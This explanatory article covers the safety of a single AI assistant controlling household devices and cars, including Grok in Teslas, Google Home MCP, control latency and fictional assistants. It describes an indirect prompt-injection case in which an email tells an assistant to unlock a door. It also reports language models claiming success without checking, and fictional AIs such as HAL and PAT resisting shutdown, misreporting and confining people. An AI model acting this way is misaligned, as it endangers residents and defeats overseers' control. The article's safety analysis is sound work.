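# Safety problems of one AI assistant controlling multiple physical devices and vehicles

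## What it means for one assistant to control many machines

An AI assistant for physical devices takes requests in ordinary language and can act on them by sending commands to machines. People have controlled lamps and thermostats by voice for more than a decade. Newer assistants run on large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text, which can turn a loosely worded request into a series of steps. Companies have also begun to put the same assistant into phones, homes and cars. Most of the safety problems of such assistants arise because a misunderstood sentence or a stolen password can affect every machine the assistant controls.

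One assistant might control a household's car, cleaning robot, front door lock, oven and heating system. When a resident leaving work says, "I'm on my way, get the house ready," the assistant might turn up the heating, send the robot back to its dock, preheat the oven and set the car's navigation for home. Nearly every such step ends up operating an actuator, a part that produces a physical effect, such as a motor, brake, valve, lock or heater. The assistant usually leaves the actuators to a local controller, the software inside a machine that runs them from moment to moment. For example, the assistant sends the oven a target of 200 degrees once, and the oven's controller switches the heating element on and off for the next hour to hold that temperature. The work is split this way because a braking car needs corrections many times a second, and a large language model often takes a second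 or more to answer.

The language model sends a command as a tool call, a structured message to outside software with fixed fields. A call to heat an oven, for example, gives the oven as the device, setting a temperature as the action, and 200 as the value. The call often goes to a hub, a service or box connected to the household's devices, which forwards it to the oven. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets AI models find and use outside tools, including device controls. Google Home is adopting it, according to *Google Home is going agentic via integration with the MCP standard* (Bonk, 2026).

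Suppose the resident asks the assistant to read out a new email that contains a hidden instruction to unlock the front door. If the assistant unlocks the door, the sender has carried out an indirect prompt injection, an attack in which an assistant treats instructions hidden in material it reads as commands from its user. One defence is least privilege, which gives a program only the permissions its current task needs, so the assistant has no access to the lock while reading email. Another is a confirmation step, in which the system asks a person to approve a command before carrying it out.

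If the hub fails, the heating, the robot and the lock may all stop receiving commands together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, one fault that disables several devices at once. Each machine should then enter its safe state, the condition meant for a machine that loses commands or detects a fault. Safe states differ between machines, so no single command can make the whole household safe. An oven should switch off, but heating in January should probably keep running at a low setting so that the pipes do not freeze. The lock has to keep strangers out and still let the family out in a fire, and a car on a motorway cannot just stop in its lane.

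### Three degrees of integration

"One assistant controls everything" can describe three different arrangements, and a product's risks depend a good deal on which one its maker has built.

In the loosest arrangement, the assistant relays commands to separate products. It turns a request into a tool call, and the product's own software carries it out. The heating system has no data about the car. Each machine also keeps the limits its manufacturer built in, so the oven has the same maximum temperature whoever sends the command. Compared with using separate apps, relaying adds the risk that the assistant picks the wrong device or the wrong value. It also puts the controls behind one account and one service, so an intruder or an outage affects more devices at once.

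When the assistant plans, it combines readings from some devices with commands to others, as it must to "get the house ready". This creates a new risk, because actions that are ordinary separately can be dangerous together. For example, a plan that includes both preheating an oven and driving off to collect a child leaves a hot oven in an empty house, and neither the oven's controller nor the car's has the information to catch this. A plan may also rely on out-of-date readings or stop halfway. Because a useful planner needs calendars, messages and web pages, it is exposed to text written by strangers.

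In the tightest arrangement, one model generates the movements. It takes in camera images and puts out steering angles for a car or joint positions for a robot, so it does much of the local controller's work. This makes its output harder to check. Software can compare a command such as "set the oven to 200" with a permitted range, and a person can approve it. A stream of small steering corrections contains no single command to approve, and the car has already moved by the time the result is visible. If the same network runs in several kinds of machine, they also share its blind spots. An object that the network fails to recognise through the car's cameras may go unrecognised in the kitchen too. That would be a common-cause failure without an outage, and every device would appear to be working.

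One product can combine different degrees of control. A car may drive itself with a neural network that generates every movement, while its dashboard assistant only relays a destination. Judging the assistant requires examining its link to the machine, however advanced either is by itself.

### What companies sell for the home and the car

By early December 2026, people could buy assistants that relay commands to household devices and assistants that handle navigation, entertainment and comfort functions in cars. Both kinds could do some planning. Tesla had announced spoken control of driving but, as far as public evidence shows, had not released it. The use of one model to generate the movements of different machines was mostly limited to demonstrations. In September 2025, for example, Google DeepMind showed its Gemini Robotics 1.5 model moving three kinds of robot, but this was still short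 of a product that controls a family's car and vacuum cleaner.

Google's assistant, Gemini, relays users' requests to household devices. As of April 2026, Google listed lights, outlets, thermostats, heaters, fans, curtains, televisions, washers, coffee makers and vacuum cleaners among the devices that Gemini on a phone could control. Users do not have to name a device. For example, "The sun is too bright in the living room" closes the blinds, and "Help me clean up the kitchen" starts the vacuum cleaner. Gemini does not unlock doors itself but opens the Google Home app, where the user can do it by hand. It also cannot complete any security action that requires a PIN.

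Google also warns that these controls are "for convenience only" and that nobody should rely on them where a failure to start or stop could injure someone. The warning is sensible but fits poorly with the list, since a heater that fails to stop could injure someone. Connecting Gemini to Google Home gives it every device that the account can reach, including any that the household adds later, which is close to the opposite of least privilege. When Gemini runs a routine, a saved sequence of actions, it skips the actions it does not support, so a resident whose bedtime routine includes "turn off the heater" would need to know whether Gemini supports that step.

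Google has extended Gemini from phones to home speakers and cars. It opened early access on the speakers in October 2025 and the next month began adding Gemini to Android Auto, which puts a phone's apps on a car's screen. Amazon announced Alexa+, a version of Alexa rebuilt on language models, for the home in February 2025. In January 2026 BMW presented its iX3 as the first car with an assistant based on Alexa+. In cars these assistants mainly handle navigation, media and conversation, and none of the launches offered spoken control of steering or brakes.

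### Grok in Tesla cars

Tesla is the most instructive case because its cars have both a supervised self-driving system and a language-model assistant. The driving system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches and stays ready to take over. The assistant is Grok, built by xAI. The two are separate pieces of software, which *Grok V9 Rolls Into Tesla Cars and X* (Tech Times, 2026) calls the most important fact about Grok's arrival in the cars.

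Tesla has given Grok more control over its cars in steps. In December 2025 it let drivers set a destination and add, remove or reorder stops by talking to Grok, and a car with FSD enabled would then drive the route, according to Tesla North's *Tesla’s New Grok Feature Lets You Drive by Voice* (2025). Grok's control is indirect, because it supplies the address and FSD decides every movement. As late as April 2026, Tesla was still telling owners on one of its pages that Grok "does not issue commands to your vehicle". Either the page was out of date or Tesla did not count a destination as a command.

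From July, Tesla's summer update let Grok make calls, play music, adjust the climate and open the glovebox, according to IT之家's *特斯拉公布2026年夏季软件更新，Grok拓展车控能力、导航记忆偏好路线等* (2026), a Chinese report on the release. The glovebox command shows that Grok can operate a physical actuator, though a very small one. The August release notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.26.6.5* list a paid data connection or Wi-Fi as a requirement for these commands, so a driver who loses the signal may also lose the assistant.

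In September 2026 Tesla separately introduced "Connectors", which link Grok in the car to the driver's inbox, calendar and files (Bailey, 2026, *Grok in your Tesla just got connected to your inbox*). Subscribers to the costlier SuperGrok Heavy plan also got a mode for multi-step errands. Connectors expose an assistant that can also choose where the car goes to messages from outsiders, and indirect prompt injection depends on that combination, though neither feature affects the steering. The cars' exposure would depend on how strictly Tesla separates Grok's ability to read messages from its ability to act.

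In June 2026 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, said that owners would be able to direct the driving itself by giving FSD orders through Grok, such as "turn right here" or "drop us off here", and that the feature was "about 3 months or so" away, according to Electrek's *Tesla teases new FSD features* (2026). In July an owner asked to direct FSD like a hired driver, and Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's AI work, replied, "Working on it". IT之家's *特斯拉正开发Grok语音控制FSD功能，未来可像与司机对话般指挥自动驾驶* (2026) reported the exchange and noted that drivers who wanted FSD to take a different turning sometimes had to hint at it by switching on the indicator early.

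The three months after Musk's statement ended in mid-September. According to release notes from about that time, in Tessie's *Version 2026.27.200*, drivers still started FSD with a button on the screen or the steering wheel. Tesla began releasing a major new version, FSD v15, on 21 November. Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* describes a live picture of the car's surroundings, better detection of potholes and debris, and routes learned from other Tesla drivers, but does not include spoken driving commands among the main additions. Spoken commands had probably not shipped by early December, although a limited test among some owners is hard to rule out.

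Elluswamy said, in remarks that Teslamagz's *Grok AI* quotes, that spoken control of the vehicle opens a whole new area of testing because "you shouldn't be able to tell the car to crash". Orders given in good faith are difficult too. Navigation software can check an address against a map, and the driver has minutes to notice a mistake. But "Turn right here" takes effect within seconds, and the car has to work out which opening the speaker meant and whether a cyclist is crossing it. FSD would have to be able to overrule the passenger. The human supervisor may not be much help, since Electrek had already found recent versions smooth enough to tempt drivers into trusting them too much.

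Tesla's machines are coming to share underlying software faster than the assistant is being integrated with them. *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the vision encoder in v15, which turns camera images into a usable picture of the surroundings, also serves Tesla's Robotaxi taxi service and its humanoid robot Optimus. Tesla says the encoder has made it 25 times rarer for drivers to have to step in to prevent something serious, but it hasn't published the underlying rate. Even if the figure holds, a defect in the shared encoder can reach cars and robots together, just as an improvement can. The shared encoder is one part of the tightest degree of integration and is already in customers' cars, though no assistant commands all the machines.

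### The Groktimus demonstration

At the start of December 2026, Tesla and SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, showed a system called Groktimus, a name combining Grok and Optimus, playing the action game Diablo IV in a live broadcast. Elluswamy said that the system controls a computer with the same technology as FSD and the Optimus robot. *刚刚，马斯克AI拿“FSD”直播打《暗黑4》，自动驾驶变自动代打！* (henry, 2026) describes a fast network that turns the last five seconds of screen video directly into mouse movements and key presses, and a larger, slower Grok model above it that chooses tactics and decides how to develop the character. Groktimus receives only the pixels a human player would see and has no access to the game's memory. During the broadcast, its character fought alongside three human players, completed an objective and returned to town for the reward.

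Most AI agents that operate a computer take a screenshot, choose an action, carry it out and take another screenshot. This is far too slow for a game like the one in Groktimus. Groktimus suggests that a language model can direct a fast controller in real time, and a household robot that took spoken orders might well have the same two layers.

Groktimus played from screen images alone, with no robot hardware (함, 2026, *머스크, 게임하는 AI '그록티머스' 라이브 공개…테슬라·스페이스X AI 통합 가속*). It operated only one computer, so the broadcast showed nothing about controlling robots or coordinating several machines. A key press in a game has the same effect every time, whereas a robot's grip slips and its loads vary. Mistakes in a game are also easier to undo, because a character that dies can start again. Elluswamy's statement about shared technology concerns the design, and only tests on physical machines can establish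 whether the skill carries over.

Some viewers doubted even the performance in the game, and a few in South Korea thought a human had briefly taken over. The broadcast showed the keys and mouse positions in use, which proved that inputs were reaching Diablo IV but not that the model had produced them.

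## From a spoken request to a moving machine

If a resident says "I'm leaving for work" in the hallway at eight in the morning, an assistant with access to the house and the car might lower the heating, check the oven, lock the front door, start the cleaning robot and set the car's navigation to the office, even though the resident named no device and requested no action. This takes nine stages, from recognising the speech to checking the result, and several usually run in software that the assistant's maker did not write.

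### From the sentence to a plan

Speech recognition turns a recording into text. The microphone has to catch the whole sentence, and the software has to get the small words right. If "leaving for work" comes out as "leaving from work", the assistant may warm the house for someone who is leaving. The text alone does not show who spoke, so any later step that depends on the speaker's identity needs that information separately.

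Interpretation turns the text into a goal, here something like "prepare the house to stand empty and the car for a commute". Home Assistant is free software that people run on their own hardware to control their homes. According to Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home*, a conventional program with a fixed list of commands processes each request first, and a language model handles only what that program cannot interpret. "Turn on the kitchen light" needs no language model, while "It's dark in the kitchen, can you help?" might. This makes simple commands faster and more predictable. A remark about leaving for work would normally go to the language model, which then has to guess a good deal, including whether a partner is still asleep upstairs.

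The assistant next finds the devices it needs by comparing the goal with an inventory of the household, and lists them with the actions each one accepts. The inventory must be complete, and its names must distinguish similar devices. Home Assistant can give the model the speaker's room, which is enough to identify the light in "turn off the light" but helps little when the person is leaving, because that involves every room.

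Then the assistant reads the state of each device on the list. On this morning, the readings show the oven at 180 degrees, the front door unlocked, the robot in its dock and the car charging. The readings are useful only if they are still accurate.

Planning combines the goal and the readings into an ordered series of steps. The order matters because the resident has not left yet. If the bolt slides out while the door is open, the door will not be locked, and if the robot starts immediately, it will get in the resident's way. The oven may have been left on by mistake or may be cooking a stew, so the assistant should ask. Other steps have to wait for an event, such as the door closing. *Bringing Gemini intelligence to Google Home APIs* (Akella, 2025) describes Roomba robots that start cleaning when Google Home's presence sensing shows that the household has gone out, and a planner could use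 the same signal. Some program then has to store the unfinished steps for ten minutes or more after the conversation ends. A language model does not normally run between requests, so the hub usually does this.

### From the plan to the machine

A permission check allows the proposed steps, refuses them or sends them to a person for approval. It should run outside the language model, since a model that has misunderstood a request may approve its own mistake. It should also check the finished commands, not just the user's words. *Building an on-device multimodal assistant for automobiles* (Ang, 2025) describes a prototype from Arm, a company that designs processors. A "guardrail" program first screens the driver's words and rejects attempts to override safety-critical controls. A supervisor program then picks the component that suits the task, and that component makes the tool call. Screening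 the words should stop a demand to switch off the brakes, but it does not catch a bad plan that comes from a harmless request.

The steps that pass become tool calls. Each must specify the right device and action and give any value in the right unit. One command in Ang's account is "Set the temperature to 70 degrees", which is comfortable in Fahrenheit and would be deadly in Celsius. A car's climate controller should reject 70 degrees Celsius as out of range. But an oven may accept 200 in either unit, and 200°C is more than 100 degrees Celsius hotter than 200°F.

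Local controllers carry out the commands. The lock's controller runs a motor until the bolt is out or something blocks it. This stage needs power, a working mechanism and a command within the machine's limits.

Finally, the assistant takes a new reading to check that the command had its intended effect, and reports the result to the resident. For a door lock, the reading must confirm both that the bolt moved and that the door is shut, because a lock can acknowledge a command without moving the bolt, and the bolt can move while the door is open. Language models sometimes report success without taking any reading.

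### Device descriptions

To find devices and form tool calls, an assistant needs a description of what each device can do. Matter is the most widely shared format for these descriptions in the home. The Connectivity Standards Alliance, an industry group, publishes it so that one device can work with systems from Apple, Amazon, Google and others. A Matter device has one or more endpoints, roughly one for each function, and each endpoint contains clusters, which are groups of related features.

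A cluster can hold attributes, commands and events. On a front door lock, whether the door is locked is an attribute, and "lock door" is a command. Events record past changes. According to Build With Matter's *Device Data Model*, each event has a timestamp, a priority and a number from a counter that only goes up. In the door bolt example in Nordic Semiconductor's *Matter Data Model and device types*, one cluster moves the bolt and another controls the alarm for unauthorised opening, so an assistant can be allowed to lock the door without being allowed to silence the alarm. Espressif, a chipmaker, describes a device with two lights, one of which has only an on/off cluster. An assistant can tell from that description that the light does not dim, and so avoid sending a dimming command that would fail.

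Google Home adds its own layer on top. Google's *Data model* sorts devices into types, each with traits, the features that software can read or control. Some traits come from Matter and others from "cloud-to-cloud" devices, which Google reaches through the manufacturer's servers. An assistant can treat a Matter lamp and a cloud-to-cloud lamp alike, but a command to the cloud-to-cloud lamp travels further and also depends on the manufacturer's servers. According to Akella, developers could access more than 750 million devices through this system in May 2025.

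Home Assistant represents a device as a set of entities, each a sensor, an actuator or some other function. A washing machine might appear as a power switch, a timer and an electricity meter. Volunteers and manufacturers write the software that translates each product into entities, so Home Assistant can work with products that don't support a common standard.

These formats make a command understandable but not safe. A heater's description includes its on/off control and perhaps its highest setting, but not whether someone has left a towel on top of it.

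### Why cars and robots lack a common command language

Matter covers many of the devices in the example household, including thermostats, locks, ovens and robot vacuum cleaners. It also covers electric car chargers, but not driving. The Alliance announced version 1.6 on 17 June 2026 (Mendes, 2026, *Matter 1.6 and Product Security 1.1 officially announced*). According to *Matter 1.6 verbindet Apple Home, Alexa und Google enger* (Ben, 2026), this version made setup easier and improved management across platforms but added no new categories of device.

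A household command usually sets a state that the device then holds, such as "locked" or "19 degrees", and it means much the same in every home. Driving commands depend on the surroundings. "Turn right" is a different manoeuvre at every junction, and at some it is illegal. Robot commands also depend on the robot's body. An instruction to bend the fourth joint by ten degrees is useless to a machine on wheels. "Tidy the table" makes sense for any robot with arms, but it leaves nearly all the work to that robot's own software. Vacuum cleaners fit into Matter because their commands cover whole tasks, such as starting, pausing and returning to the dock, and the products are similar enough to share them.

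Partial standards exist. The Vehicle Signal Specification, from an association of car companies, gives common names to data such as speed and door position, and many robot developers use the message formats of the Robot Operating System. Neither lets an assistant control whichever car or robot a customer buys. Business reasons probably matter as much as technical ones. A carmaker is responsible for how its cars behave and gains little by letting another company's assistant control them.

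Each vehicle still has its own set of tools for the assistant to use. Arm's prototype gives its assistant tools for the climate control, sunroof, cabin lights, media and emergency calls, partly through MCP. But MCP doesn't ensure that "open" means the same thing for different makers' sunroofs, or that a sunroof stops if it touches someone's hand.

### Google Home MCP

Since 16 September 2026, Google has let outside assistants use its descriptions and controls through Home MCP, a service in early access. Google names Claude, OpenClaw, Hermes and its own Antigravity among the programs that can connect. *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a connected assistant can reach every device in the Google Home account, from Nest doorbells and thermostats to Matter light bulbs, along with the history of its events.

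Google's early testers used it mostly for information. They had assistants summarise footage from several cameras, so a parent could ask what the children did after school and get the clips. They also asked them how many loads of laundry had run in a week. An assistant can send a spoken message to a speaker when it finishes a long task, or build a control panel to replace Google's app. The same connection lets the assistant operate the devices.

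Setup is laborious. The user creates a project in Google Cloud, Google's service for developers, and turns on the interface to the home. The user then configures OAuth, a sign-in method that gives a program access to an account without sharing the password. Next, the assistant asks the user to log in and grant permission. Google suggests letting the assistant do the configuration, but Constantin found that the prompt Google supplied for this still pointed to a test system. Access is limited to US subscribers to the Premium Advanced plan, which costs $20 a month. The difficulty of setup probably keeps careless users away for now, but a household that lets the assistant handle it may not learn much about the access it has granted.

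According to HelenTech's *Google Home、米国で MCP に対応。Claude や Antigravity からデバイス操作やカメラ履歴の参照が可能に*, Google applies rate limits, which cap the number of requests in a given time, and safeguards that forbid actions such as unlocking a door. The block on unlocking doesn't affect a resident leaving for work, who only needs the door to lock, but it would be inconvenient if the resident came home that evening with full hands. Google also warns in its developer documentation that, depending on the assistant, a connection "can result in unexpected or even undesired behaviour".

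The warning reflects how Home MCP divides the work. The outside assistant interprets the spoken request and makes the plan, while Google supplies the devices and readings and delivers the commands. Google receives a command to turn on a heater without the conversation that led to it. It can refuse a whole class of commands, as it does with unlocking, and it can stop a program that sends hundreds of commands, but it can't tell a single command to heat the wrong room from a correct one.

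Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* describes a similar connection with more settings. The owner can limit an assistant to selected entities or make the main connection read-only. But by default, a new installation exposes every set of tools, including any added later, and one of those sets can perform any action in the system, although the connection requires an administrator's account. Claude asks for permission before it uses a tool unless the user has chosen to always allow it. This confirmation step is in Claude's app, not the hub, so another assistant connected to the same house may not ask.

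### Why the language model stays out of the fast loop

A controller runs in a loop, measuring something, comparing the measurement with a target, making a correction and measuring again. An oven can do this every few seconds. An anti-lock braking system, which keeps the wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard, checks wheel speed on the order of 100 times a second. The controllers in a robot arm's joints commonly repeat the loop about 1,000 times a second.

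Language-model assistants are far slower. Arm's prototype took just under five seconds to get from the driver's words "Pair my phone to the car's Bluetooth" to the result, not counting the pairing itself. The prototype used mock vehicle data, so this time also excludes any delay from a real car. Home Assistant's developers timed a small language model on a home graphics card. The speaker began to talk after five to seven seconds when the speech software waited for the full answer, and after about half a second when it started on the first few words. Starting early in this way doesn't work for controlling a device, because the device needs the complete tool call before it can act.

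Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second, or 108 kilometres per hour, and a command to brake takes 2 seconds to come back from a language model. The distance covered is speed multiplied by delay:

30 metres per second × 2 seconds = 60 metres

At that point the car has not begun to slow down. Hard braking on a dry road reduces its speed by about 8 metres per second every second, so it stops after roughly another 56 metres. The delay has about doubled the stopping distance. A brake controller that runs 100 times a second makes 200 corrections in those 2 seconds, and the car moves only 30 centimetres between corrections.

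Delay can also cause overcorrection. In a shower with a long pipe between tap and head, a person who feels cold water may turn the tap too far before the heat arrives, and then the water turns scalding. A steering system that acts on a picture 2 seconds old can similarly swing from side to side, because it is correcting errors that no longer exist.

Human drivers also often need a second or more to react to something unexpected. They cope by looking ahead and by leaving the fastest work to the car's local controllers. Future language models may well match a human's reaction time, but a good average would not be enough, because a control loop needs every answer before a deadline. A model that usually replies in 0.3 seconds may take 4 seconds when its answer is long or the network is busy.

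The acceptable delay depends on the command. A delay of minutes is acceptable for the heating, and a few seconds for the front door. The spoken driving orders that Tesla has promised may allow less. At 10 metres per second, a normal speed in town, a 2-second delay after "turn right here" takes the car 20 metres further, which may be past the turning.

### Slow reasoning and fast movement in robots

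Robot developers have dealt with the difference in speed by using more than one model. Google DeepMind's first Gemini Robotics system, from March 2025, placed a large model in a data centre and a small one on the robot. The large model responded to the camera images and the instruction in under 160 milliseconds. The small one turned that response into movements, and the whole process from image to movement took about 250 milliseconds. Four decisions a second would make the robot move jerkily, so each response contained a short sequence of movements, which developers call an action chunk. Playing these movements in order gave the robot 50 commands a second, which controllers in its joints then carried out.

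The drawback of action chunks is that, for a fraction of a second, the robot moves based on an outdated picture of its surroundings. This hardly matters when it lifts a cup from a table, but it could if a child reaches for the same cup.

Gemini Robotics 1.5 followed in September 2025 and added a separate reasoning model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which makes the plan and can use outside tools such as web search. It passes each step in ordinary language to the model that generates the movements. To sort rubbish, for example, it can look up the local recycling rules and then direct the other model to put a bottle in a particular bin. The American company Figure reported a similar division in its Helix system for humanoid robots, with a large model that updates 7 to 9 times a second and a small one that updates 200 times a second. Groktimus also has the same two layers.

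Dividing the work between a slow and a fast model is attractive for a household assistant because the slow model could be the same one that handles the heating and the calendar, while each robot would bring its own fast model. The division also restores a readable command, such as "put the knife in the drawer", that software or a person can check before the robot moves. This check does not cover the arm's path, which the fast model works out afterwards. The fast model can also skilfully carry out an outdated instruction, so the robot needs a way to stop without waiting for the slow model.

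### Cloud and local processing

The language model can run in a company's data centre or on a computer in the house or car. A data centre can run the largest models, but every request has to travel over the internet, and an outage at the data centre can affect every household at once. A local model keeps recordings and camera images on the device and works without an internet connection, but it has to be small enough to run on that device's hardware.

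Arm's prototype used a larger model for images and a compact one with 4 billion parameters for text, and stored the numbers in both with only 4 bits each to save memory. Together the models took up 14 gigabytes. Ang put the average memory of a car in 2025 at 16 gigabytes, some of which the car would need for other things, and expected the figure to triple by 2026. The team also prepared the model's fixed instructions in advance, which doubled the speed on a test question about fuel capacity. The prototype ran on a rented Amazon server with about the computing resources of a car, so the test did not cover heat, vibration or competing software.

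Home Assistant's developers found that local models needing 8 gigabytes or more of graphics memory performed nearly as well as the big cloud models in tests of home control. The gap was probably small because most household requests are easy. A large model should help most with unusual requests that have many steps.

Many homes will mix local and cloud processing. A hub in the house can turn on the kitchen light by itself and send "I'm leaving for work" to a model in the cloud. Claude connects to Home Assistant from the cloud even when the user types into the desktop program, so the owner has to make the hub reachable from the internet. Owners may overlook that the hub, which once accepted commands only from inside the house, can then be reached from outside.

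### Old readings, lost messages and repeated commands

Even a perfect plan can fail while being carried out. One cause is stale state, a stored reading that no longer matches the device. Google stores device states in a database called Home Graph. Google's *HomeGraph API* describes one function that lets a device maker's service report a new state and another that returns the state Home Graph currently holds. If a report goes missing, the second function can still return the old, incorrect state.

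Shared devices add to the problem. Silicon Labs, another chipmaker, gives the example of a Matter door lock connected to both an Apple HomePod system and Samsung's SmartThings. Each system keeps its own record of the lock's state. When someone unlocks the door through one system, the other's record is out of date until the lock sends an update. If someone turns a key by hand and the lock has no sensor to detect it, both records become wrong.

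Sensor readings can also become outdated while the assistant works. Home Assistant can give a model a text snapshot of all the entities it may use. If the model then spends six seconds planning, someone may have opened the door before it acts. The assistant should therefore reread the critical devices just before acting, or attach a condition to the command, such as "lock only if the door is closed", for the local controller to check.

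Lost messages cause a different problem. Suppose the hub sends a robot a start command and receives no reply. The command may have been lost, or the robot may have started and its reply may have been lost, and the hub cannot distinguish between the two. Resending the command is right if the original never arrived, but it could cause harm if the robot has already started.

Whether a repeated command does harm depends on how it is worded. "Set the heating to 17 degrees" has the same result however many times it arrives, a property engineers call idempotence, but "Lower the heating by 3 degrees" lowers it by 6 if it arrives twice. A command that opens a closed garage door and closes an open one is worse, because a repeat undoes the first command and can leave the garage open all day. Designers can avoid much of this harm by sending target states instead of changes. Some actions, such as a pet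 feeder releasing a portion, have no target state, so the hub should give each command a unique number and the feeder should ignore any number it has already handled.

Commands also need an expiry time. If the network delays a command to close a garage door by twenty minutes, a child may be standing under the door when the command arrives. In Matter, a command to lock or unlock a door has to arrive within a short period that the sender announces beforehand.

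A language model can defeat these precautions even when they work correctly. When a tool call times out, the model may try again, and the new call will normally get a new number, so the feeder treats it as a new order. Retries are safer in the ordinary software beneath the model, which can resend the command under the same number. The model should receive one of three results: done, failed or unknown. "Unknown" is the hardest to handle, since the resident may already have left home. For the front door, the assistant should check the lock's status again and, if it still gets no answer, tell the resident that the door may be open.

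## How fiction and design concepts picture a single controlling assistant

Film and television writers imagined one machine controlling a house, a car or a spaceship decades before anyone could buy an assistant that controlled the heating. Their inventions are still the best-known depictions of such an assistant. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, tried to build JARVIS from the *Iron Man* films for his own home, and reporters still use the name as shorthand for new products. The writers put plot ahead of safe design, and in their stories a command nearly always reaches the right machine and works the first time.

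### Six fictional assistants

| Assistant and work | What it controls | Whom it obeys | Who can stop it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JARVIS, *Iron Man* films (from 2008) | Tony Stark's house, workshop and armoured flying suits | Stark | Stark | It loses power, and later an enemy AI tears it apart |
| KITT, *Knight Rider* (1982–86) | One car, plus other people's electronics when the plot needs it | Its driver, Michael Knight, within limits | Anyone who can reach a hidden switch under the dashboard | Enemies damage it, and technicians rebuild it |
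| HAL 9000, *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | A spaceship, including its doors, small craft and life support | The crew and the mission's planners | An astronaut who pulls out its modules by hand | It reports a fault wrongly, then kills most of the crew to avoid disconnection |
| Proteus, *Demon Seed* (1977) | An automated house that it has taken over | Nobody | Nobody inside the house | It imprisons the woman who lives there |
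| PAT, *Smart House* (1999) | A family's house | A father and son who want different things | Its designer, until it restarts itself | It locks the family indoors for their own protection |
| VIKI, *I, Robot* (2004) | Its maker's headquarters and newest household robots | Its own reading of the laws that protect humans | Someone who reaches its core | It orders the robots to confine people to their homes |

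KITT has the best controls of the six. The hidden switch comes with a dial that turns off selected systems, and a separate function locks the AI out of the driving controls but still lets it object. Michael drives in normal cruise mode, KITT drives in auto cruise, and they share the driving in pursuit mode. But KITT can overrule Michael when he is wilfully endangering his own life, and KITT decides what counts as danger. Spoken driving orders in a Tesla would also raise the question of who decides that.

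The people in *2001* and *Smart House* get into trouble partly because the ways they have to stop the machine depend on the machine itself. HAL controls the ship's doors and refuses to let the astronaut David Bowman back in. He survives because he can open an emergency airlock by hand. In *Smart House*, PAT's designer shuts the system down, but PAT switches itself back on after hearing the father remark that the family doesn't need it. An off-switch that the software can reverse is a design fault, whatever the software's goals are.

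The machines in these two stories do terrible or absurd things with instructions that people gave them, so "rebellion" describes their behavior only loosely. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel of *2001*, HAL cannot reconcile its orders to report information accurately with its orders to hide the mission's purpose from the crew. PAT becomes overbearing after a thirteen-year-old boy trains it on 1950s television to act like a mother and the boy's father then asks it to be more responsible with the children.

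In *Demon Seed*, a research computer called Proteus breaks into its inventor's home through a terminal there. One system already controls the house's doors, shutters and appliances, so Proteus needs to take over only that system to trap the inventor's wife, on whom it then forces a pregnancy. *I, Robot* shows a common-cause failure on the scale of a country. VIKI commands the new robots through a permanent network link, and they all return to normal once the hero destroys VIKI. Sonny, the one new robot that resists VIKI throughout, has no such link.

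*Iron Man 3* (2013) briefly shows the most realistic malfunctions. One of Stark's suits grabs his partner in bed while he is having a nightmare, and Stark thinks he called it unintentionally in his sleep. Later, JARVIS flies him to Tennessee, following a flight plan it had prepared earlier and that nobody cancelled when his circumstances changed. In *Iron Man 2* (2010), an enemy takes over the connection to a suit and operates it with the pilot still inside.

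### Design concepts from 1987 to 2001

In Apple's 1987 Knowledge Navigator video, a professor talks to an assistant that appears on a tablet screen as a figure in a bow tie. It takes his calls, keeps his diary and finds research papers. It operates no machinery, so its worst mistake would be a missed call or a wrong figure in a lecture. Companies now offer assistants that do this kind of office work and also control heaters and cars, so a misread diary entry can send a car to the wrong address.

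In *The Computer for the 21st Century*, Weiser (1991), a researcher at Xerox PARC, proposed an alternative to the single assistant. Each room would have hundreds of small computers, so ordinary that people would stop noticing them. He regarded "knowledge navigators" as a transitional step. He compared the small computers to electric motors. An early factory had a single engine that drove dozens or hundreds of machines through shafts and pulleys, until cheap motors gave each machine its own power. By 1991 the manual of a typical car listed 22 motors, and drivers had no reason to think about any of them. Weiser used the comparison to show how motors had become invisible, but it also applies to outages. When the factory's engine stopped, all the machines stopped too, and a house that depends on one assistant has the same weakness.

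Weiser also described a morning in such a world, in which an alarm clock detects that its owner is about to wake and asks, "coffee?" The clock recognizes only "yes" and "no", so it can hardly misunderstand her, and the question acts as a confirmation step. But a clock limited to two words cannot infer that someone's plans for the day will leave an oven on in an empty house. Weiser's main worry was privacy, because a single rogue device could record everything that happened in a room.

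Ten years later, the European Commission's advisers wanted to know what life might be like in 2010 with "ambient intelligence", computing built into everyday surroundings. *Scenarios for Ambient Intelligence in 2010* (Ducatel, Bogdanowicz and colleagues, 2001) presents four stories compiled with the help of 35 experts. In one, a business traveller named Maria has a rented car that opens as she approaches and a hotel room that adapts to her tastes and runs a bath when she asks. She still drives the car herself and browses the news with an ordinary remote control. In another, a commuter named Carmen asks by voice for a shared ride to work. On her way home, a city-wide system lowers the top speed of every motor vehicle because the air is bad. The system thus has authority over thousands of moving cars, though limiting their speed is a much narrower power than steering them.

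The experts worried about control and thought ordinary people should have an "off-switch" within reach. They also listed dependability and security among five technical requirements. They were too optimistic about compatibility. Ducatel and colleagues reported that the group expected common platforms for connecting devices around 2003 or 2004, but the first version of Matter, a smart-home standard, came out only in 2022.

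### Zuckerberg's home-built Jarvis

In January 2016 Mark Zuckerberg announced that he would spend the year building a simple AI to run his home, "kind of like Jarvis in Iron Man", according to the World Economic Forum's *Mark Zuckerberg’s 2016 resolution* (2016). He planned to control the music, lights and temperature by voice, and to have the system recognise friends' faces and let them in. By December he had spent about 100 hours on it and most of this worked.

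Zuckerberg found connecting his household equipment harder than the AI. In *Mark Zuckerberg Introduces His Smart Butler, Jarvis, to the World*, he wrote that it was much more complicated than he had expected. One system ran his lights, thermostat and doors, another played music, and the television and the camera in his daughter's room came from two other companies. He had to reverse-engineer some of the connections before he could turn on a light from his computer. Many appliances had no connection at all. A switched socket can cut the power to a toaster, but on modern toasters he couldn't push the bread down with the power off, so he found a 1950s model that allowed it. Fortune (2016) included the lesson under the heading "Home AI Has to Be Able to Connect Everything".

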